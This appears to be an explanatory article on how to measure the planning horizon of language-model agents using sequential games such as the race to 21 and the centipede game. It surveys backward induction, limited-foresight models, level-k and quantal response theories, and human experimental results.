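# Measuring how far language-model agents reason ahead in sequential games

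## Sequential games and what it means to look ahead

In a sequential game, players move in turn, and each can take earlier moves into account. Examples include chess and a negotiation in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses. Whether a move is good depends on how the opponent will reply, what the first player can do after that, and so on to the end of the game. Players differ in how much of this chain they work through before they move. Experimental economists have studied this difference in people for several decades, using games small enough to solve completely. Researchers can have a language model play the same games to study how far ahead it reasons.

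### A race to 21

The simplest of these games is a race game. Two players take turns adding 1, 2 or 3 to a running total that starts at 0. Whoever brings the total to exactly 21 wins, and nobody may go past it. There are no dice or hidden cards. Game theorists call this perfect information, which *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) defines as each player knowing all the preceding moves when it is their turn.

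A ply is one move by one player, so a move and the reply to it are two plies. A race to 21 lasts at least 7 plies (if both players always add 3) and at most 21.

A game tree shows every course the game can take. It starts at the root, where the total is 0 and the first player must choose. Three branches lead from there to totals of 1, 2 and 3, three more lead from each of those, and so on. Each point in the tree is called a node. At a decision node a player has to move, and at a leaf the game is over and the result is recorded. The tree for this small game has 223,317 leaves, one for each sequence of 1s, 2s and 3s that adds up to 21.

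The game is easy to solve by hand if you work backward from the end instead of searching from the root. A player who faces 18, 19 or 20 wins at once. A player who faces 17 must leave one of those totals, and the opponent then wins. So 17 is a losing position, a total from which the player to move loses against correct play. The totals 14, 15 and 16 are winning positions because each allows a move to 17. A player at 13 has to leave one of those three, so 13 is also a losing position. Repeating this reasoning shows that 9, 5 and 1 are losing positions too. The first player therefore wins by moving to 1 and then answering every addition of *n* with 4 − *n*. If the first player opens with 2 or 3 instead, the opponent can move to 5 and win the same way.

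| Total before the move | Correct move | Plies left if the winner plays correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18, 19 or 20 | to 21 | 1 |
| 17 | none: every move loses | 2 |
| 14, 15 or 16 | to 17 | 3 |
| 13 | none | 4 |
| 10, 11 or 12 | to 13 | 5 |
| 9 | none | 6 |
| 6, 7 or 8 | to 9 | 7 |
| 5 | none | 8 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | to 5 | 9 |
| 1 | none | 10 |
| 0 | to 1 | 11 |

The same method works for other targets and ranges. If players may add anything from 1 to *k*, the losing positions are *k* + 1 apart, counting back from the target. The textbook's example is a race to 100 with additions of 1 to 10, where the losing positions are 89, 78, 67 and so on down to 12 and 1. Drawing the first four plies of this game's tree would take 10,000 nodes.

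Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010), in *Experience and insight in the Race game*, distinguish two ways to approach such a problem: forward analysis, which starts from the current position and traces where each move could lead, and backward analysis, which starts from the target. They also point out that a player who works backwards can reason about the positions themselves, which have a natural order, without searching the game tree. In the race to 21, that means considering 22 totals instead of 223,317 possible games.

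### Backward induction and equilibrium

The general form of this reasoning is backward induction, which solves a game from its last decisions to its first, replacing each decision with its best outcome. Apt and Simon (2022) present it as a short algorithm in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*. The algorithm picks a decision node whose branches all end in leaves and selects the branch with the highest payoff for the player who moves there. It copies the payoffs from the end of that branch onto the node and removes all the node's branches, so that the node becomes a leaf. It repeats these steps until only the root remains.

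The result is a choice for every decision node, including the many that these two players will never reach. A player's strategy is a plan with one choice for each node where that player might have to move.

Strategies need to be checked even at positions that never arise, because a Nash equilibrium, the usual notion of equilibrium, can include blunders there. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose the first player in the race to 21 follows the winning rule, and the second player's strategy includes the blunder of adding 1 at 18. The two strategies still form a Nash equilibrium, because the first player's rule never leaves the opponent at 18. The second player loses either way and gains nothing by correcting the blunder.

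Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium closes this gap by requiring the players' strategies to be best replies to one another from every point of the game, whether or not play reaches it, which rules out the blunder at 18. Apt and Simon prove that in any finite game with perfect information, every run of backward induction produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and every such equilibrium comes from some run.

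A game can have several subgame-perfect equilibria because of ties. At 17 all three moves lose, so the algorithm may pick any of them. "Equilibrium play" means play consistent with a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Every legal move from a losing position in the race qualifies, so only moves from the other totals can be mistakes. The phrase "from every point" in the definition is useful to researchers because it lets them judge a player who starts at 14 as well as one who starts at 0.

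### The centipede game

Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981. Backward induction is just as easy to carry out in this game, but the answer strikes most people as odd. Two players take turns choosing either to take the larger share of a growing sum, which ends the game, or to pass. A four-move version starts with two piles of coins, one of 4 and one of 1. The first player may take the pile of 4 and leave the other player the single coin. If the first player passes, both piles double and the second player faces the same choice. If nobody has taken after four moves, the piles double a last time and the first player receives the larger one.

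| Move | Player who decides | First player's coins if the game ends here | Second player's coins if the game ends here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Second | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | First | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Second | 8 | 32 |
| Nobody takes | | 64 | 16 |

At move 4 the second player can take 32 coins or pass and receive 16, so they take. At move 3 the first player can therefore get 16 by taking or 8 by passing, and takes. At move 2 the second player can get 8 by taking or 4 by passing, and takes. At move 1 the first player can get 4 by taking or 2 by passing, so they take, and the game ends with 5 coins paid out of a possible 80. Both players would have received far more if they had passed at every move.

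McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) note in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* that all standard equilibrium concepts predict the game will end on the first move, provided each player knows the other's payoffs. A longer game does not change this prediction. Apt and Simon work through a six-move version whose only subgame-perfect equilibrium has both players stopping at every node, and they add that critics sometimes cite this result against subgame perfection.

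The argument also depends on what the players believe about each other. If the first player thinks the second will pass at move 2 with probability *p*, and plans to take at move 3, then passing at move 1 is worth 16*p* + 2(1 − *p*) coins on average, against 4 for taking. Passing is better whenever *p* is above 1/7. A player can thus understand the backward-induction argument and still pass, because of a modest doubt that the opponent understands it too. Robert Aumann's theorem, which Apt and Simon discuss, removes this doubt by assuming that the players' rationality is common knowledge (everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on). Under that assumption, play reaches the backward-induction outcome in games without relevant ties, including this one. The race to 21 needs no such assumption, because a move to 17 wins whatever the opponent believes or does.

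### A language model as a player

A language-model agent is a language model together with a program that a researcher writes so that the model can play the game. The program sends the model the rules and the current position as text, for instance that the total is 14 and that it may add 1, 2 or 3. It extracts the move from the model's reply, checks that the move is legal, and updates the total. It then gets the opponent's move from another model, a person or a fixed routine, and sends the model the new position.

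In some set-ups the model gives only its move, while in others it first writes out text, called a reasoning trace. *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (2025) proposes building backward induction into language-model agents so that they show how they reached a decision as well as the decision itself. If an agent wasn't built to reason backwards, its trace has to be interpreted along with its moves. When the model gives only a number, the moves are the only evidence.

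### One move, several explanations

Suppose the total is 14 and the agent correctly adds 3. The agent may have searched three plies ahead and seen that 17 wins. It may instead have applied a remembered rule, "leave 1, 5, 9, 13 or 17", which requires no search and which a model could have learned from its training text. Or it may have been lucky, since an agent that picks among the three moves at random gets this one right a third of the time. Gneezy and colleagues describe the same problem with human players, whose right choice "may be done for the wrong reason, or by sheer chance."

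Luck is the easiest of these to deal with, because a researcher can calculate what chance alone would produce. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), which scores language-model agents at individual decision nodes in games with hidden information, compares their sequential rationality with that of a player who chooses uniformly at random. The random player scores 0.381 in Kuhn poker and 0.452 in Leduc poker, both tiny versions of poker, and 0.557 in the bluffing game Liar's Dice. A raw score of 0.5 is therefore above the random baseline in both poker games but below it in Liar's Dice.

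Suppose the agent at 14 adds 2 and leaves 16. This is a mistake because the opponent can then go to 17. Short lookahead would explain it, because an agent that sees only one ply ahead finds no immediate win and has no reason to prefer any of the three moves. This is the explanation of most interest here. Mantovani's *Limited backward induction* uses its title as the term for backward induction that covers only the nearby nodes. But a misread rule explains the move equally well. In a common version of the game, the player who says 21 loses. The losing positions are then 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0, so moving from 14 to 16 is perfect play. An agent that misread the rule could therefore make this mistake even if it looked ahead to the end of the game.

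The agent's preferences may also differ from those the researcher assumes. In the 2015 textbook, a tree with outcomes at its ends is not yet a game until each player has a ranking of those outcomes. In its example, two partners are dissolving a partnership worth $100,000. The senior partner may offer an even split or a 70–30 split in her own favour, and if the junior partner refuses, the case goes to court and leaves the junior partner with $20,000. If both care only about money, the junior partner accepts $30,000, so the senior partner should offer the 70–30 split. A junior partner who would give up $10,000 to punish an unfair offer refuses it, so a senior partner who knows this offers the even split. The offer changes because the junior partner's preferences change, while both players look equally far ahead in the two versions.

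A language model's ranking of the outcomes is even harder to establish, because the coins in its prompt are only words. This makes play in the centipede game especially hard to interpret. An agent that prefers a total payout of 80 coins to one of 40 will pass at move 4 even if it has considered the whole game tree. Economists face the same ambiguity with people. In *Availability of Information and Representation Effects in the Centipede Game*, Crosetto and Mantovani (2012) describe existing explanations as appealing either to failures of backward induction or to preferences under which the observed play makes sense.

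A model can fit a player's moves well without showing how the player reasons. Level-k models are a standard tool in this literature. They assume that a level-0 player moves at random and that each higher-level player best responds to an opponent one level below. In a footnote to *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, Schipper and Zhou (2024) say they do not know how level-k thinking relates to actual thought processes, and suggest that "level-k best response" would be a better name. The same caution applies to claims that an agent looks a certain number of plies ahead. To support such a claim, a researcher needs positions where short lookahead, full backward induction, a remembered rule and a different goal would each lead to a different move, and enough moves at each position to rule out chance.

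An evaluator who credits a model with planning eleven plies ahead because it wins every race to 21 may have measured its memory of a well-known puzzle. The same model might fail once the target and the range change. An evaluator who sees a model pass in the centipede game may underrate its planning just as badly. Such mistakes affect decisions about how long an agent may act without a human check, and judgments about whether it could take a harmless-looking step now to get a result many steps later.

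## Defining the planning horizon before measuring it

An agent's planning horizon is the number of plies ahead whose consequences affect its choice. To measure it, a researcher needs a model that predicts a move for each possible horizon. Mantovani (2012), in *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions*, built such a model from limited backward induction for games of perfect information.

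### From sight to a move

Mantovani's model begins with sight, which is what the player knows about the game. A player with a sight of *L* stages knows every course the game can take over the next *L* stages, and the payoffs along the way. (In games where players alternate, a stage is a ply.) Sight doesn't include reasoning about what anyone will choose. In a laboratory, it normally reaches the end of the game because the experimenter explains all the rules and payoffs. If the payoffs only arrive at the end, players need sight that far to play sensibly, as in chess, where they need to know that checkmate wins. Tennis players can try to win points without knowing how many sets make a match.

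Foresight is the number of stages, *K*, over which the player reasons strategically, and it cannot exceed sight. In Mantovani's model, *K* rises with the stakes and falls with the complexity of the game. Complexity depends on how many endings are in sight and how much effort thinking takes the player. Mantovani gives no formula for either effect, so the model cannot be used to predict a person's *K* in a new game. It does imply that a horizon is specific to both the player and the game, so a player with a horizon of three plies in a race with additions of 1 to 3 may have a different horizon in a race with additions of 1 to 10.

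The player then cuts the game tree *K* plies ahead, leaving a restricted game tree. The positions where this tree stops need values, because the game has not ended at most of them. Mantovani derives each value from the final payoffs still possible from that position. Suppose the next mover can end the game with a payoff of 8 to our player, or continue to a position where the last move gives our player 0 or 2. The simple average of the three payoffs is 3.3, and the midpoint of their range is 4. If every remaining move is random, the expected payoff is 4.5, because half the time the game ends at once with 8.

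Mantovani does not choose between these rules, and he also allows a player to use the best or the worst payoff. He only asks that a rule meet some mild conditions. One of them, dominance, requires that if everything reachable from one position is at least as good as everything reachable from another, the first position gets at least as high a value. (His formula for the midpoint has a minus sign where it needs a plus. As printed, it would break this condition.)

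Once the cut-off positions have values, the player solves the restricted tree by backward induction and makes the first move of the solution. At its next turn, the player draws a new tree that reaches further into the game and solves it from scratch, so the new solution may contradict the old plan. Within each tree, the player assumes that the next mover looks *K* − 1 plies ahead, the mover after that looks *K* − 2 ahead, and so on, including when the mover is the player itself.

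Mantovani illustrates the procedure with a bargaining experiment by Johnson and colleagues (2002). Two people divide $5. If the responder rejects the offer, the sum halves and the roles switch, for up to three rounds. In the last round $1.25 remains and the proposer can keep practically all of it, so full backward induction leads to an opening offer of about $1.25. A proposer who looks only as far as the second round must estimate what the third is worth without solving it. Under the midpoint rule, it is worth $0.625 to each side. The second-round proposer would then offer about $0.63 and keep $1.87 of the remaining $2.50, so the best opening offer is $1.87. Playing against robots removes most reasons for generosity, and people who did so offered $1.84 on average. This is strikingly close to the prediction, but Mantovani chose the horizon and the valuation rule after the results were known,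 and a mixture of quite different players could produce the same average.

The valuation rule matters for measurement because a good rule can make an agent appear to look further ahead than it does. Turrini (2018), in *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight*, values cut-off positions by averaging over random continuations to the end of the game, as many game-playing programs do. Suppose an agent at 14 in the race to 21 uses this rule and looks one ply ahead. If both sides move at random, the player who faces 17 wins one time in three, while the player who faces 15 or 16 wins slightly more than half the time. The agent therefore moves to 17, the correct move, which should require three plies of lookahead. It would also find 13 from 10, 11 or 12, where a full calculation takes five plies. Mantovani argues that the valuation rule is irrelevant in the race game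 because winning and losing both remain possible from the positions being compared. This argument holds for the midpoint rule but not for averaging over random play.

A horizon estimated from moves in one game thus depends on an assumption about how the agent values what lies beyond that horizon. Observing more games can reduce that dependence. Ke's *Boundedly rational backward induction* studies a single decision maker who looks a fixed number of stages ahead and lumps together all later stages, and shows that preferences over decision trees uniquely identify this model.

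When *K* reaches the end of the game, the restricted tree is the whole of the remaining game, and the values at its cut-off positions are actual payoffs rather than estimates. Solving the tree therefore produces equilibrium play, so a player with a foresight of three makes equilibrium moves over the last three plies of any game, however poor the opening was.

### A game of four plies

Ana and Ben divide 10 points in a game of four plies. Ana opens Left or Right, Ben answers up or down, Ana plays bold or safe, and Ben then picks one of the two remaining outcomes. The table lists Ana's points, and Ben gets the rest.

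| Plies 1 and 2 | Ben's final choice after bold | Ben's final choice after safe | Average of the four outcomes | Value with plies 3 and 4 solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, up | 10 or 1 | 6 or 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Left, down | 10 or 3 | 7 or 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Right, up | 5 or 3 | 4 or 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Right, down | 6 or 4 | 5 or 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a foresight of four, Ana solves the whole game. At ply 4 Ben picks the outcome that is worse for her, so after Left and up she should play safe and take 3. The same reasoning for the other rows gives the last column. Ben answers either opening with up, which leaves Ana 3 points after Left and 4 after Right, so she opens Right.

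With a foresight of two, Ana stops after Ben's reply and uses the averages. She still expects him to answer up, but she now values Left at 5 and Right at 4, so she opens Left. The midpoint rule gives the same choice. At ply 3 she can see to the end of the game and realizes that Ben would never leave her the 10, so she plays safe for 3 points. With a foresight of three she would still open Left, because she would not see as far as Ben's last move. If she valued each position by its worst outcome, a foresight of two would be enough for her to choose Right.

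In the example, the final payoffs influence Ana even when she looks only two plies ahead, because they enter the averages. But she ignores which player chooses among them. A ply is therefore inside the planning horizon if the choice a player would make there affects the agent's current move.

Changes to the table can test this. One change keeps the outcomes in each of the two Left rows but pairs them differently. The first row becomes 10 or 6 after bold and 3 or 1 after safe, and the second becomes 10 or 7 after bold and 4 or 3 after safe. The averages stay the same, so Ana with a foresight of two still opens Left. With a foresight of four, she switches from Right to Left, which is now worth 6. Another change starts from the original table and cuts the 10 and the 6 in the first row to 4. The solved values stay the same, so Ana with a foresight of four still opens Right. But the row's average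 drops to 3, so with a foresight of two she switches from Left to Right.

### Rival explanations

Several other theories produce mistakes early in a game and good play later. In Ana's seat they predict the following.

| Player | Ply 1 | Ply 3, after Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foresight of one ply | Left | bold |
| Foresight of two or three plies | Left | safe |
| Foresight of four plies | Right | safe |
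| Solves the last two plies and stops | either | safe |
| Level-1 | Left | bold |
| Level-2 | Right | safe |
| Agent quantal response equilibrium | Left at most 51% of the time | either, with safe more likely as errors become rarer |
| Full foresight, but expects Ben to slip at ply 4 more than a third of the time | Left | bold |

A player might begin at the true end of the game, work backwards and give up after a few steps. According to Mantovani, Gneezy and colleagues lean towards this account of their race-game players. If Ana has solved plies 3 and 4 but has not connected them to her opening, she has no reason to prefer Left, so she should choose it about half the time, whereas a foresight of two predicts Left every time. The two accounts also differ in what a player learns first in a longer game. A player who works back from the true end finds the route to the main prize before the route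 to anything nearer, which is why Mantovani's experiment adds an intermediate prize.

Level-k players, by contrast, consider the whole tree but misjudge the opponent. Level-1 Ana believes that Ben moves at random. She expects 5.5 from playing bold after Left and up, and 6.5 from playing bold after Left and down, so she values Left at the average, 6, and Right at 4.5. Unlike a player with a foresight of two, she still believes at ply 3 that Ben moves at random, and she plays bold. In Schipper and Zhou's model, players revise their beliefs during the game. They assume the opponent has the highest level that is below their own and fits the moves so far. This does not help a level-1 player, because level 0 is the only lower level. In *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games* (Ho and Su, 2013), players learn from earlier games, and the model converges to backward induction as the game is repeated.

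Play in the race game is harder to explain with level-k models. Because a winning move there does not depend on the opponent, no player at level 1 or above should ever miss one. Only level-0 players should make mistakes, and nothing in the model makes those mistakes less frequent near the end of the game.

Agent quantal response equilibrium allows mistakes at every ply and makes them rarer when they lose more points. In its usual form, the probability of a move is proportional to *e* raised to the power λ*u*, where *u* is the move's expected payoff given that everyone errs in this way, and λ measures precision. Play is random when λ is zero and approaches equilibrium as λ grows. If Ana and Ben have the same λ, her probability of opening Left is at most 51% for any λ, because Left is only attractive if Ben blunders often, and a λ that low makes Ana's own choice nearly random too. If Ana opened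 Left in a large majority of games, that would count against this model. So would flawless play at ply 4, which limited backward induction predicts. Agent quantal response equilibrium predicts that Ben will sometimes miss a gain of 2 points there and, less often, a gain of 9.

Raising the stakes may not distinguish quantal response from limited foresight. Quantal response predicts fewer mistakes when all payoffs double, and in Mantovani's model higher stakes can increase foresight, which also reduces mistakes.

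Finally, Ana may see the whole game but doubt that Ben will play well. Suppose she expects him to answer up at ply 2 but to choose the wrong outcome at ply 4 with probability *q*. After Left, bold is worth 1 + 9*q* and safe is worth 3 + 3*q*. Right is worth 4 unless *q* is above one half, when it is worth slightly more but still less than Left. Opening Left is better than opening Right if *q* exceeds one third, and bold is then the better follow-up. Left followed by safe therefore suggests a short horizon, unless Ben's good reply at ply 2 has removed her doubt.

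*Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020) shows that people act on such doubts. Its players take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 items from a box of nine, in the version of the race where the last move loses. The second mover can always win. Before play, each player asks to move first or second, and the computer grants one of the two requests at random. Winning as the second mover pays 200 units, winning as the first mover pays 500, and losing pays 50. Asking to move first is therefore worthwhile only if the opponent has at least a one-third chance of making a mistake.

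Rampal gave 74 people twelve rounds of practice and then mixed them with 80 newcomers. The practised players asked for the first seat significantly more often when he told them that their opponent was new, even though this meant giving up a certain win. In the mixed rounds, opponents' mistakes gave them a winning position from the first seat 15 times, and they won all 15. They understood the game well, so a researcher who scored only their choice of seat would have underestimated their planning horizon.

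### Related theories of limited foresight

Rampal explains these results with a concept he develops in *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (2022). Players differ in how many stages they can see, are unsure how far their opponents see, and revise their beliefs about this as the game proceeds. The 2020 paper uses the midpoint rule where foresight stops. The main addition to Mantovani's model is a far-sighted player who knows that others may be short-sighted and takes advantage of it. In Mantovani's model, a player who sees to the end of the game can't do this because they play as if the opponent will make no mistakes.

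Rampal compared three models on the first three mixed rounds of the nine-item game. Limited foresight equilibrium had the highest log-likelihood, −924.3, against −947.1 for Ho and Su's level-k model and −949.1 for agent quantal response equilibrium with separate error rates for practised players and newcomers. Its lead is statistically clear over level-k but weak over quantal response (one-tailed *p* = 0.082). Without an added error term, level-k assigns zero probability to 13.4% of the data, and limited foresight to 1.4%. Among pairs of newcomers, whose foresight should be the shortest, quantal response fitted better than limited foresight, at −274.8 against −291.8. The models differed more in a second experiment with thirteen items, where practised players could only infer their opponent's skill from an earlier game. The log-likelihoods there were −944.2 for limited foresight, −1111.9 for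 level-k and −1488.8 for quantal response.

A player can be both short-sighted and error-prone. Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2024) found in *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* that a quantal response model modified to allow limited foresight explained contestants' departures from equilibrium well. Many contestants seemed to consider only their chances of beating the next contestant.

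Philippe Jehiel's limited forecast equilibrium (1995) is an earlier, related idea. As Mantovani describes it, players alternate moves in an endless game, forecast what will happen within a limited horizon, and choose the action with the best average payoff over that horizon. In equilibrium their forecasts are correct. Mantovani's players are usually wrong about what comes next, because they credit each later mover with less foresight than that mover may have. His model is meant for people who are new to a game, while correct forecasts are more plausible for players with long experience. Jehiel later extended his idea to games with simultaneous moves. In 2001 he showed that moderately patient players with limited forecasts can sustain full cooperation, but not defection, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting yields a higher payoff in any single round but mutual cooperation yields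 more than mutual defection.

Computer scientists developed a similar theory from chess. In *Short Sight in Extensive Games*, Grossi and Turrini (2012) give the player at each position a finite set of visible continuations and a ranking of positions, for instance by material. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a sight-compatible subgame-perfect equilibrium if every move is the first step of a backward-induction solution to the part of the game the mover can see. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists. In their example, Black looks two moves ahead, counts pieces and advances a pawn that will become a queen. White moves its king forward, Black's only legal move is to promote the pawn, and White then gives checkmate.

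Grossi and Turrini describe players who assume that their opponents see at least as much as they do, whereas Mantovani's players assume that their opponents see one ply less. The calculation is identical if both models use the same cut-off and the same values, because the cut-off is one ply closer for the next player. The more important difference is in which positions a player can see. Mantovani's player sees everything up to *K* plies ahead and groups together everything beyond that. Grossi and Turrini allow a player to follow one line deeply while overlooking a reply to the very next move, so a single number of plies describes such a player poorly.

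An agent's score is not a reliable measure of its planning horizon, because players who see further do not always do better. Ewerhart and Winter show in *Limited Backward Induction as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that a longer horizon benefits a player in strictly competitive games, but not in general. Liu (2016), in *Preference at First Sight*, gives an example with no opponent in which seeing further leads to a worse result. Alice chooses left or right twice, and she ranks the results, from best to worst, as right-right, left-left, right-left and left-right. If she can see only left-right and right-left at the start, she goes right, then discovers right-right and takes it. If she can also see left-left, she goes left and can no longer reach right-right.

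### What the horizon does not count

The *k* in a level-k model counts steps of reasoning about other people's reasoning. Level-1 Ana works through all four plies of her game using the simplest possible model of Ben. Turrini's formal model represents the moves a player can see separately from the player's beliefs about what others see, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. In his example, Ann moves first, and Bob and Charles may move after her. She can see several moves open to Charles but believes that he sees only one, so she predicts he will play it. To predict Bob's move, she considers what Bob thinks Charles can see. Her chain of beliefs could change without affecting how many plies she examines.

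The number of steps an agent carries out also differs from its planning horizon. In the race to 21, an agent that adds 1 at every turn may make ten moves without looking ahead, while an agent that plans eleven plies ahead from the start may need only six moves to win. The task time horizon that evaluators report for language models also measures finished work rather than lookahead. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

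The length of a reasoning trace is poor evidence of the horizon. A language model playing as Ana can write a page about the average outcomes of Left and Right without considering what Ben will do at ply 4. It can also write out the full four-ply solution and then choose the move with the better average outcome. A model that answers with a single word may have taken Ben's last choice into account without writing about it. Pairing the outcomes differently in the two Left rows provides the same test for all three cases. If Ben's last choice affects the opening, the model should switch from Right to Left.

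## Using the race game as the basic test

The four-ply game between Ana and Ben distinguishes a horizon of two plies from one of four only if Ana cares only about her points and expects Ben to play well. Mantovani and several other experimenters chose the race game because it requires much weaker assumptions about the players.

One player wins the race and the other gets nothing, so the players cannot split the prize fairly or make it bigger by cooperating. A player can be generous only by losing on purpose. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) had chess players race to 100. They note that the correct strategy suits every player except one who values the opponent's payoff above their own.

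When one person makes all the moves for a side, beliefs about the opponent matter little because each player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. Tutić and Grehl (2017), in *A Note on Disbelief in Others regarding Backward Induction*, gave participants in a similar game a choice of two lottery tickets. One was certain to win if their side took the last ball and certain to lose otherwise. The safer ticket had a 70% chance of winning if their side won the game and a 30% chance if it lost. People chose the safer ticket more often when they had a team member. Those who looked up their team member's score for backward induction chose it less often when the score was higher.

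A player who looks only a few moves ahead can't tell which positions in the race are better until the target is within that range, unless the player values positions by imagining random play. Without such estimates, the player's moves should be no better than chance until the target is within range, and correct from then on.

### The general solution in plies

With a target of *M* and additions of 1 to *k*, the losing positions are *M* − (*k* + 1), *M* − 2(*k* + 1) and so on. Once a player has left the opponent on one of these, they can reach the next by answering each addition of *n* with *k* + 1 − *n*. From any other total, the correct move is to add the remainder when the distance to the target is divided by *k* + 1. If the starting total is a losing position, the second player can force a win.

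Only one of the *k* moves is correct, so a player who moves at random makes an error with probability (*k* − 1)/*k*. That is 67% when players may add up to 3 and 83% when they may add up to 6. (The figure is lower within *k* of the target, where some moves would overshoot it.)

Suppose a player moves to the *j*-th losing position before the target. That move is one ply. After each reply by the opponent, the player moves to the next losing position, reaching the target after *j* such pairs of plies. Seeing that the first move wins therefore takes 2*j* + 1 plies.

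Mantovani's race starts at 1 and ends at 66, with additions of 1 to 6.

| Total before the move | Correct move | *j* | Plies needed to see that it wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 to 65 | to 66 | 0 | 1 |
| 53 to 58 | to 59 | 1 | 3 |
| 46 to 51 | to 52 | 2 | 5 |
| 39 to 44 | to 45 | 3 | 7 |
| 32 to 37 | to 38 | 4 | 9 |
| 25 to 30 | to 31 | 5 | 11 |
| 18 to 23 | to 24 | 6 | 13 |
| 11 to 16 | to 17 | 7 | 15 |
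| 4 to 9 | to 10 | 8 | 17 |
| 1 or 2 | to 3 | 9 | 19 |

This count is stricter than the rule of thumb in Mantovani's thesis. Under that rule, a player with a foresight of one finds the win when the distance to the prize is less than *k*, a player with a foresight of two when it is less than 2*k*, and so on. A player at 56 would therefore need a foresight of only two, because two moves can cover the remaining 10. But the opponent makes the second move, so the player must look ahead to a third ply, their own, to be sure of winning. The gap widens with distance from the target. At the start of the game, 65 short, the rule of thumb gives a foresight of 11, while the full calculation takes 19 plies.

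A player can sometimes find the correct move with one ply less, by seeing that every other move loses. At 58, a player who looks two plies ahead sees that the opponent can reach 66 from any total between 60 and 64, so 59 is the only move the opponent can't immediately refute. At 53, the second ply doesn't help, because no legal move goes beyond 59. Over the six totals from 53 to 58, a player who picks at random among the moves they can't rule out will be right 41% of the time on average, compared with 17% for guessing among all legal moves.

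The totals just after a losing position, such as 53 and 46, are therefore the most demanding. But the correct move there is always to add 6, so a player who adds 6 every time gets them all right. To distinguish that player from one who reasons ahead, an experimenter needs positions spread across the whole interval between losing positions.

### What students do

Gneezy and colleagues ran a short version with 72 people. The race started at 1 and ended at 15, and players added 1 to 3 on each turn, so the losing positions were 3, 7 and 11. Each person played 20 rounds against the same opponent. The player who won more rounds received $20 and the other received nothing. If they tied, each received $4.

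| Total before the move | Correct move | Plies needed | Errors in rounds 1–10 | Errors in rounds 11–20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 to 14 | to 15 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 to 10 | to 11 | 3 | 9.0% | 0.7% |
| 4 to 6 | to 7 | 5 | 33.9% | 4.3% |
| 1 or 2 | to 3 | 7 | 51.8% | 11.7% |

Errors became more common with every extra pair of plies, in both halves of the session. On the first move of the first round, 59% of players made an error, close to the 67% that guessing would produce. In the last round, players made one error in 145 moves from winning positions, and all 72 described the optimal strategy when the experimenters asked how they had played. Players made their last error at 8, 9 or 10 in round 1.4 on average, at 4, 5 or 6 in round 4.7, and at 1 or 2 in round 8.1.

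A horizon estimated from this game thus depends heavily on when it is measured. The same person may look like a three-ply player in round 2 and a perfect one in round 12 because they have learned how this game works. Their general ability to look ahead has presumably not more than doubled in half an hour.

The players learned more than a list of numbers. Of the 72 players, 52 went on to play ten rounds of a second game, a race from 1 to 17 with additions of 1 to 4. Its losing positions are 2, 7 and 12, so anyone who kept aiming for 3 and 11 would lose to a good opponent. In both games, working out the opening move takes seven plies. In the first five rounds of the second game, players made errors on 32.6% of their moves from 1, compared with 51.8% in the first half of the first game, even though guessing fails 75% of the time in the second game. Nobody made an error after the sixth round.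 Players who had solved the first game sooner also tended to solve the second one sooner.

Sixteen other people played ten rounds while saying their thoughts aloud. One of them worked backwards and solved the game before making a move. The others began by trying something to see what would happen, and five recited long sequences of moves and replies. These five couldn't keep track of the whole tree, so they dropped branches, often by assuming that the opponent would make the move that let them win. After reaching 11, players saw that every move from it lost, worked out that they should aim for it, and in later rounds applied the same idea to 7 and 3. Four of the sixteen never extended it to 3.

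Even after players had stopped making errors, they took longer over moves further from the end, averaging 6.6 seconds at 8, 9 or 10 compared with 4.0 seconds at 12, 13 or 14. Textbook backward induction would not produce this difference, because a player who has worked out that reaching 11 wins can ignore the moves after it. Gneezy and colleagues conclude that people ran through the remaining moves again each time to check their answer, as the people who spoke aloud did.

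Butler, Dufwenberg and Sundaram (2010), in *Epiphany in the Game of 21*, studied how people come to realize that such a game has a solution. Their players added 1 or 2 to a total that began at 0, in one race to 21 and another to 6. (Mantovani reports additions of 1 to 3 in the longer race, but Gneezy and colleagues, writing in the same issue of the journal, report 1 or 2 for both.) The losing positions are the multiples of 3, so the second player can always win. Seeing this from the second player's first move requires looking ahead 13 plies in the race to 21 and three in the race to 6.

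Most participants failed at the long race at first. Some people played the short race first and others the long one, and comparing them showed that solving the short race helps with the long one. Gneezy and colleagues doubt that a separate short race is necessary, because a long race already contains one. A player who reaches 11 in the race to 15 is in effect starting a new race with 4 left to go. In both accounts, players jump suddenly from playing the opening almost at random to playing it perfectly, and a model in which the horizon grows by a ply or two at a time would describe that poorly.

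Mantovani's longer race gives short-sighted players more chances to make mistakes. He had 48 students play the plain version eight times, with a new opponent each time. In the first four games, about 80% of moves from 1 or 2 were errors, hardly better than guessing. The error rate was still around 60% for moves to 52, which take five plies. In the last four games, the error rate stayed above 40% until players were close enough to aim for 45, which takes seven plies.

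Mantovani's players fell into two rather different groups, which averages hide. Some made no errors, or only one at the very start. Most of the others made their last error when they should have moved to 38, 45 or 52, and played correctly after that. By the last four games about 40% had a perfect record, but this figure overstates how many could play perfectly. A player who always leaves the opponent in a losing position gives them no correct move to miss, so even a weak opponent finishes without an error, and their horizon can be impossible to measure.

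Counting wins is even less informative than counting errors. *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (2023) uses a race to 21 against a computer to measure participants' ability to reason backwards, and acknowledges that luck can significantly affect who wins. For example, if two people who look only one ply ahead play each other, one of them has to win.

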